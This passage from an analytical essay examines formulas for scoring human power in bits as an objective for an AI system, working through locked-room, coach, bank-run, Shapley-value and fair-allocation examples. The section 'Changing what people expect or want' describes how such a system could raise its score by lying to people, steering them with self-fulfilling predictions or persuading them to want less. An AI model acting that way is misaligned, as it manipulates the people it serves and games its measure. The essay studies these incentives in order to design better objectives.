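Cohen's coach, which has 40 seats for 100 hotel guests, shows the advantage of considering demand. Suppose each guest independently wants to go with probability 0.3. On average 30 guests want seats, and more than 40 do only about 1% of the time. Even then, most of them get a seat, so a guest who wants one succeeds about 99.9% of the time. With ζ = 1, the sum is 99.9 bits out of a possible 100, whereas the joint count is 5.14 bits below 100. A system that used the sum would therefore gain almost nothing by ordering a second coach, which fits Cohen's view that the guests' collective unfreedom may be merely technical.

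But the designer needs a basis for the figure of 0.3, and Heitzig and Potham want to avoid relying on beliefs about what people want. If the system gives equal weight to "go on the trip" and "stay at the hotel", the expected number of guests who want seats is 50 out of 100. A guest who wants a seat then has an 80% chance of getting one, and the sum falls to about 85 bits.

The effect is larger for the telephone network. If "call now" and "do not call now" have equal weight, the expected number of callers is about 500, for 100 lines. Each caller has a 20% chance of getting through, and the sum is 263 bits. If each subscriber actually wants to call 3% of the time, almost every call gets through, and the sum is nearly 1,000 bits. Without information about demand, the system would therefore devote a lot of resources to relieving congestion that hardly ever happens.

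Equal weights also make the results depend on how finely the designer divides the goals. If the designer splits "leave" into "leave and turn left" and "leave and turn right", two of the three goals involve leaving, although neither the door nor what people want has changed. The assumed demand in the locked room then rises from 50% to 67%, and a person's chance of getting out falls from 0.20 to 0.15. Yet with ζ = 1, the sum rises from 2.63 bits to 3.79 because the list now includes two ways to leave.

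Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the system starts without assumptions about people's goals and gradually learns which goals are more likely. The system could get the estimate of 0.3 for the coach this way, but it would then rely on the kind of information the original proposal tried to avoid. They also warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of human behaviour. In the locked room, a model that wrongly predicted that few people want to leave would be convenient because it would make everyone's power look greater than it is.

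*Measuring Freedom in Games* (Rommeswinkel, 2021) also takes account of how people behave, but measures freedom by the information that players' strategies carry about their outcomes. Suppose each person in the locked room goes for the key 10% of the time. The information about each person's own exit then sums to 2.54 bits, compared with 7.24 bits for Heitzig and Potham's power with ζ = 1. If nobody ever goes for the key, the information falls to zero, while the sum of Heitzig and Potham's power rises to 10 bits. Their measure thus counts options that people seldom use, whereas the information measure counts an unused option as no freedom.

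### When many people want the same thing at once

The calculations above assume that people's wants are independent, but a single event can make many people want the same thing. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a fire, and everyone wants to leave if there is one and nobody does otherwise. Each person still wants to leave half the time, but anyone who does is competing with all nine others, so their chance of success is 0.10 instead of 0.20.

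Telling the system that the others' wants move together is not enough, because Heitzig and Potham's formula fixes Ann's goal and then averages over the others' goals independently of hers. Half the time the others all want to leave and she has a one in ten chance, and the rest of the time none of them do and she is certain to succeed, so her average chance is 0.55. With ζ = 1, this gives the ten people 6.32 bits in total, while the correct chance of 0.10 gives 1.38. To avoid this error, the system has to consider what the others are likely to want when Ann wants to leave.

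Bank runs are harder to model because people withdraw money partly in response to what they expect others to do. Suppose each of the ten depositors in the earlier example independently needs money early with probability 0.2. The bank can pay eight of them the promised amount, and the chance that nine or ten need it is about four in a million. The weighted sum would therefore treat withdrawals as practically certain to succeed. But if there is a 5% chance of a rumour that makes everyone withdraw, the chance of a shortage is at least 5%. Estimating each person's needs more accurately would not reveal this risk, because the model assumes that people withdraw independently.

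Heitzig and Potham's model can partly capture such effects, because people's behaviour can depend on what they expect of one another. In the 2025 version, people have fixed beliefs about how others behave. These beliefs can reflect social norms and need not be correct. A designer could give every depositor the belief that others will rush to the bank, but would have to do so in advance. In an actual run, people change their expectations as they watch the queue grow.

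The 2025 version treats uncertainty about the AI system differently, modeling people as planning for the worst action that the system's commitments still allow. This resembles the strict guarantee. Heitzig and Potham make this assumption to encourage the system to make commitments, because each action the system rules out can only improve the worst case that people plan for. They do not regard the assumption as realistic. When they score a person's power, they instead use what the system is expected to do and average over other people's goals.

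### Changing what people expect or want

If the score depends on how people behave, a system can raise it by changing their expectations. Heitzig and Potham warn that their system might deceive people about one another in situations where people acting separately tend to produce a bad result for everyone.

Suppose the locked room's door jams, and nobody gets out, whenever two or more people try to leave. Each of the ten people wants to leave half the time. If everyone who wants to leave tries, a person who tries succeeds only when none of the other nine does, which happens one time in 512. With ζ = 1, the sum is 0.03 bits. Now suppose the system falsely tells each person that the others will almost certainly be at the door, and this discourages four in five of those who want to leave from trying. Someone who wants to leave then gets out about 7.7% of the time, counting the times they don't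 try as failures. The lie alone raises the sum to 1.08 bits.

An honest system could do better by organising a lottery among those who want to leave. Their chance would then be 20%, and the sum would be 2.63 bits. The incentive to deceive is therefore strongest where the system can influence people's beliefs but cannot help them coordinate.

Heitzig and Potham's proposed penalty on false beliefs would discourage the lie about the door, because people would expect a crowd that the system did not. But it would not stop the system from making predictions that come true because people believe them. If the system tells depositors that nobody will rush to the bank and they all believe it, nobody will. Their beliefs match the system's predictions, so there is no penalty. Preventing a rush may be welcome when the bank is sound, but the system could also stop people from making a justified complaint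 together by telling them that nobody will complain. Heitzig and Potham doubt whether such influence is always undesirable, since the system would use it only when it increases total human power by their measure.

In the original locked room, where several people can reach for the key without jamming the door, false beliefs about the others cannot raise the sum with ζ = 1 as long as the assumed demand stays fixed. If each of the ten wants to leave half the time, five want to leave on average and at most one can, so the average chance of success for those who want to leave cannot exceed one in five, a limit the lottery already almost reaches.

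But if the system learns what people want, it can raise the score by changing their wants. Suppose it persuades the ten people that there is little worth leaving for, so the chance that each wants to leave falls from 50% to 10%. With ζ = 1, the sum rises from 2.63 bits to 7.24, although the door still lets out only one person. The penalty does not apply, because nobody has a false belief about what the others will do. A designer can remove this incentive by fixing the weights on people's goals in advance, but then the system cannot learn that only 30 of the 100 hotel guests are likely to want a seat.

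## Dividing the joint total among individuals and groups

A single figure for the group does not show who holds the power, and individual figures based on guarantees or success rates may not add up to the joint total. A designer who wants both a correct total and a figure for each person can calculate the joint total first and then divide it. Game theorists usually do this with the Shapley value.

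### Averaging over every order of joining

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explains the calculation by imagining that people join a group one at a time, in random order. Write v(S) for the number of bits that the members of a group S can achieve together. Each person gets credit for what they add to v when they join, and their share is the average of this credit over all possible orders:

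share of person i = average of [ v(people before i, plus i) − v(people before i) ]

The shares add up to the joint total. In any single order, v rises from zero, when nobody has joined, to the joint total, when everyone has, so the additions sum to that total. The shares are averages of these additions across orders, so they have the same sum.

For two people in the locked room, the calculation has four steps.

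1. Suppose that anyone who has not yet joined stands aside. Ann alone can stay or leave, which is 1 bit, and so can Ben. Together they have three feasible combinations, or log2 3 = 1.585 bits.
2. If Ann joins first, she adds 1 bit and Ben then adds 0.585.
3. If Ben joins first, he adds 1 bit and Ann adds 0.585.
4. Each person's average is 0.79 bits, and the two shares add up to 1.585 bits instead of 2.

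With ten people, the first to join adds 1 bit, the second 0.585 and the tenth only 0.14. Everyone is equally likely to be in each position, so each person gets a tenth of 3.46 bits, or 0.35. If the door lets everyone out, each person adds a full bit whatever their position. A system that used these shares would therefore value that door more highly. It would also prefer ten bicycles, at 1 bit per person, to one car and one boat, at 0.68 bits per person.

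The shares also show who has the power. If Ann alone decides who leaves, she gets all 3.46 bits and the others get nothing. A designer can put the shares into Heitzig and Potham's inequality-averse formula, which gives −3.18 if Ann decides and −2.98 if all ten can reach the key. Using the shares this way satisfies their axiom of individualism, because the formula uses only one figure for each person.

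Shapley notes that his method is the only one that meets three simple requirements: symmetry, efficiency and additivity. Symmetry means that people who contribute equally get equal shares, and efficiency means that the shares use up the whole total. Additivity means that when two separate games are combined, a person's share is the sum of their shares in each. Additivity suits a measure in bits because the joint counts of independent situations, measured in bits, also add.

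One of Shapley's examples is a market in which a pair of gloves is worth $1 and a single glove is worth nothing. If one person has a left glove and two others each have a right glove, the first gets 67 cents and the others get 17 cents each. The same split applies to a door that opens only if Ann turns her key while Ben or Cara pushes. Whether it opens is 1 bit, of which Ann gets 0.67 and the others get 0.17 each. Ben gets some credit even though Cara could replace him, because in one of the six orders in which the three can join, he comes after Ann and before Cara.

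### What people outside the group would do

To calculate v for part of a group, the designer has to assume how everyone else will act. So far, outsiders have stood aside. Suppose instead that they compete for the key, and that Ann is always faster than Ben. Ann alone can still choose whether to leave, so she has 1 bit. Ben alone has none, because Ann takes the key whatever he does. If Ann joins first, she adds 1 bit and Ben adds 0.585. If Ben joins first, he adds nothing and Ann adds all 1.585 bits. Averaging over the two orders gives Ann a share of 1.29 bits and Ben 0.29.

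| What the outsider does | Ann alone | Ben alone | Ann's share | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands aside | 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Reaches for the key, and chance decides if both do | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Reaches for the key, and Ann is always faster | 1 | 0 | 1.29 | 0.29 |

For two people, the division depends only on the difference between what each could do alone. Ann's share is half the joint total, plus half of her solo figure minus half of Ben's. The assumption about outsiders therefore matters only when one of them has an advantage, but then it matters a great deal. If all ten people compete and always reach the key in the same order, the fastest gets 1.68 of the 3.46 bits and the slowest gets 0.014.

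This sensitivity can be useful. With Heitzig and Potham's formula, Ann and Ben's unequal shares give −0.29 and equal shares give −0.21. A system that assumed competition would therefore gain by moving the key to where Ben can reach it as quickly as Ann, while one that assumed outsiders stand aside would gain nothing by moving it.

Shapley defines v(S) as what a group can be sure of winning whatever the others do. He warns that this can be too pessimistic if the others could carry out their worst threats only by harming themselves. For example, Ben can stop Ann from leaving only by leaving himself, and he may want to stay. The economist John Harsanyi modified v to account for this harm. But to use his version here, a designer would have to know how much Ben wants to stay, and the point of measuring options was to avoid relying on what people want.

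Engineers face the same problem when several senders share a channel. *A Review of Cooperative Game Theory* describes the Shapley value as the central point among the lists of contributions, one for each order in which people join. For the display that shows how many people pressed a button, those lists are the two most unequal ways of dividing the 1.5 bits, and the Shapley value is their midpoint, which gives each person 0.75 bits. La and Anantharam's *A Game-theoretic Look at the Gaussian Multiaccess Channel* considers outsiders who can do more harm, because users can form coalitions and threaten to jam the channel to argue for a larger share.

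Shapley's method also assumes that the members of a group can freely transfer what they win, as they can with money. Ann and Ben cannot do this with bits. If they agree that Ben deserves more power, Ann can promise to let him have the key, but she cannot give him a fifth of a bit. The shares still describe how much each person contributes to what the group can do, even if people cannot collect them.

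### Credit within a team of learning agents

Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted Shapley's averaging to find out, without using rewards, which agents in a team of trained artificial agents had helped their teammates. Their method processes the agents' actions one at a time in a random order and credits each agent with the change its action makes to the decisions of agents later in the order. One version of the score rises when those later agents become more certain of what to do next, and another rises when the agents' preferred actions become more alike.

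In the first of three simulated games used to test the method, all the agents had to surround the same apple and pick it up together. When one agent moved into position below an apple, the others became more certain of their next moves, and the expected reward rose. Over 500 episodes, agents that helped the team usually did so by making their teammates more certain, leaving them fewer worthwhile actions to choose from. In a game of tag, by contrast, the predators did better by keeping their own choices open as they approached their prey. In simulated football, no player had a noticeable average effect on whoever had the ball.

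These scores differ from shares of a joint option count. In the first game, an agent could earn credit while its teammates' options shrank. The study shows that researchers can use marginal contributions to analyse teams of learning agents, but it did not test how to divide the 1.585 bits in the locked room. Selmonaj and colleagues also caution that averaging over all marginal contributions can make the results less accurate.

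### A power figure for every group

Heitzig and Potham suggest another approach in a footnote to their axiom of individualism. A designer could define any group's collective power as how well its members can attain collective goals. The total would then depend on the collective power of every group, including those with one member.

They do not develop the idea, but a small calculation shows that it can distinguish the two rooms. With only Ann and Ben, the groups are Ann, Ben and the pair. If those outside a group stand aside, Ann and Ben have 1 bit each in both rooms. The pair has 1.585 bits in the room with one exit and 2 bits in the room that everyone can leave, so any total that rises with every group's figure will rank the second room higher. Heitzig and Potham's formula, applied to the three groups with ξ = 1, gives −0.42 for the first room and −0.32 for the second.

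The table extends the calculation to ten people, who form 1,023 groups.

| Arrangement for ten people | Formula applied to individuals | Formula applied to all groups | Plain sum over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked room with one exit | −2.32 | −7.53 | 2,589 |
| Room everyone can leave | −2.32 | −5.82 | 5,120 |
| Each owns a bicycle | −2.32 | −5.82 | 5,120 |
| They share one car and one boat | −1.74 | −5.49 | 4,947 |

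The formula now ranks the two rooms correctly, but it still ranks the car and the boat above the bicycles. It gives most weight to the groups with least power, mainly small ones, and groups of up to four people have more feasible combinations with the shared vehicles. The ranking changes only if ξ is below about 0.3, because the formula is then closer to a plain sum. The designer could instead assume that outsiders compete. Any two outsiders could then occupy both vehicles, so no group of eight or fewer would have any control over them. The shared vehicles would score about −10, and the bicycles would score far higher. Adding group figures therefore does not by itself guarantee the right choice.

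The plain sum over groups ranks the bicycles first, but its size is no longer meaningful. The joint count for the ten cyclists is 10 bits, while the sum is 5,120 bits because each cyclist belongs to 512 groups and adds one bit to each group's count.

Ay, Polani and Virgo (2019), in *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory*, divide the information that several sources together carry about a target into nonnegative shares for individual sources and for combinations of them. The shares add up to the original amount, so this credits groups without inflating the total. Some of this information may be available only from a combination. For example, if a staircase light has a switch at each end and two people flip them independently and at random, neither switch alone reveals whether the light is on, but both together do. It seems more natural to credit that bit to the pair than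 to give each person half of it. The shares still depend on how people behave, because the method divides the information their actions actually carry, not the most they could carry.

### Choice sets that people can use together

Economists who study fairness ask whether people have equal opportunities, which could mean letting everyone choose from the same set of options. William Thomson's survey *Fair Allocation Rules* traces this idea to the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm. It points out that if a planner fixes the set before knowing what people want, their choices may add up to more than is available.

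Thomson's (1994) solution is to use a family of choice sets instead of a single one. Everyone still chooses from the same set, but the planner can pick that set according to people's preferences. Whatever those preferences are, at least one set in the family must lead to choices that everyone can have at the same time. Thomson calls a family satisfactory if it meets this condition and every feasible result it produces is efficient, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off.

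Markets with equal incomes provide such a family under standard assumptions. Suppose Ann and Ben divide ten apples and ten loaves, and each has an income worth half of everything. Ann spends 90% of her income on apples and Ben spends 60% of his. If an apple costs one loaf, Ann wants nine apples and Ben wants six, so together they want five more than there are. If an apple costs three loaves, each has an income worth 20 loaves and can choose from the same set of bundles. Ann buys six apples and two loaves, and Ben buys four apples and eight loaves. Both can have what they chose because their purchases add up to exactly ten apples and ten loaves.

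The test applies only to the choices people actually make. If an apple costs three loaves, each person who spends everything can choose among seven combinations of whole apples and loaves, with zero to six apples. That makes 49 pairs of choices, but ten apples and ten loaves are enough for only three of those pairs, so the sum would still overcount these options. Fair-opportunity theory is a rule about which equal choice sets a planner can offer, not a corrected way of adding up options.

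In the locked room, a planner could offer everyone the choice between staying and taking a lottery ticket. Each ticket would give a one in three chance of leaving if three people want to leave, and a one in ten chance if ten do, so one person leaves in either case. A fixed one in ten chance would also be feasible for three people, but wasteful, because seven times out of ten nobody would leave. In the room that everyone can leave, the planner can guarantee an exit to everyone who wants one. The rooms therefore differ under the theory, but the planner has to find out how many people want to leave before setting the odds.

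When equal freedom is impossible or inefficient, Kolm (2009) turns to second-best principles, including maximin principles, which favour the people with the least freedom. Thomson's survey also discusses a weaker test that allows choices people could not all have. An allocation passes if each person likes what they get exactly as much as their favourite option in some common set, even if nobody could supply all those favourites together. Critics of a closely related test, which compares what people get with identical bundles, object that those bundles may not be feasible. Thomson replies that economists often judge real outcomes by comparing them with hypothetical ones. Someone might defend the sum of bits in the same way, although the sum gives a group credit for the impossible combinations themselves, while Thomson's test uses impossible choices only to judge an allocation that can actually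 happen.

### The number of groups

Both the Shapley value and Heitzig and Potham's alternative require a figure for every group. With n people there are 2ⁿ groups, counting the empty one, so each additional person doubles the number of figures needed. Ten people form about a thousand groups, and thirty form more than a billion. For a large group, even one figure can be hard to calculate.

Selmonaj and colleagues reduce the work by drawing orders at random instead of using every order. For thirty people, a thousand random orders require at most 30,000 group figures, and the estimated shares are correct on average. This makes the number of groups manageable but doesn't reduce the work of computing each figure.

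Symmetry simplifies the calculation more. If ten people are in the same position, only the size of a group matters, so ten figures are enough. Shapley gives a formula for cases with very many small participants, where a group's result depends smoothly on a few totals, such as its land and labour. The designer can then calculate shares from those totals without examining each group. But people in the same position always get equal shares, so the division is least informative about who has power in the cases where it is easiest to calculate.

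A designer might save work by counting only some groups, such as households, firms and towns. The designer then faces Schmidt's problem of deciding which groups matter again, and the choice affects the results. If the designer counts only individuals and groups of up to four, the shared vehicles score higher than the bicycles even by the plain sum over groups. Counting every group avoids this decision, but five strangers then count as much as a family of five.

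### What a share leaves out

A Shapley share measures what a person contributes to the joint total, which can differ from what that person can do. Ann's 0.79 bits in the locked room correspond to 1.73 options, but she has two options if Ben stays and one if he leaves. If she is always faster than Ben, her 1.29 bits correspond to 2.45 options, although she can still only stay or leave. She gets the extra credit for making it possible for Ben to leave, which he can do only if she holds back.

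Voting is an exception because a voter's share has a clear meaning. Suppose three people decide yes or no by majority. The decision is 1 bit, and each voter gets a third of it. If the voters join in a random order, each has a one in three chance of completing the majority. If all three instead vote independently and at random, each has a one in two chance of being able to change the result, so the chances add up to 1.5. The total exceeds 1 because either member of the majority in a two-to-one vote could have changed the result, and both are counted.

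In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2025) propose a measure of a person's options. They consider procedures in which people report their preferences and no one can gain by lying. A person's menu is the set of outcomes they could get by changing their own report while everyone else's stays the same. Basteck and Lojkine call a person's influence over their own outcome freedom, and their influence over other people's outcomes power. If one procedure gives everyone at least as large a menu as another, whatever the others report, it also leaves everyone at least as well off. Under fairly weak assumptions, the reverse is also true.

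Individual menus sometimes add up to the joint total. Suppose ten people each take one of ten plots of land, choosing in a fixed order. The first has a menu of ten plots, the second nine, and the last only one. Together their menus come to 21.8 bits, exactly the joint count for the 3,628,800 ways of assigning the plots. Each figure describes a real choice, but the fixed order gives the most freedom to whoever chooses first. Drawing the order by lot would give everyone 2.18 bits on average, which is also each person's Shapley share if people outside a coalition leave its members free to choose any plots.

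In the locked room, however, adding up people's menus can overcount again. Suppose a guard asks the ten people in a fixed order whether they want to leave and lets out the first who says yes. If the first person wants to go, that person has a menu of two outcomes and everyone else can only stay, so the total is 1 bit. If nobody wants to go, any one of the ten could have left by saying yes, so each has a menu of two outcomes and the total is 10 bits.
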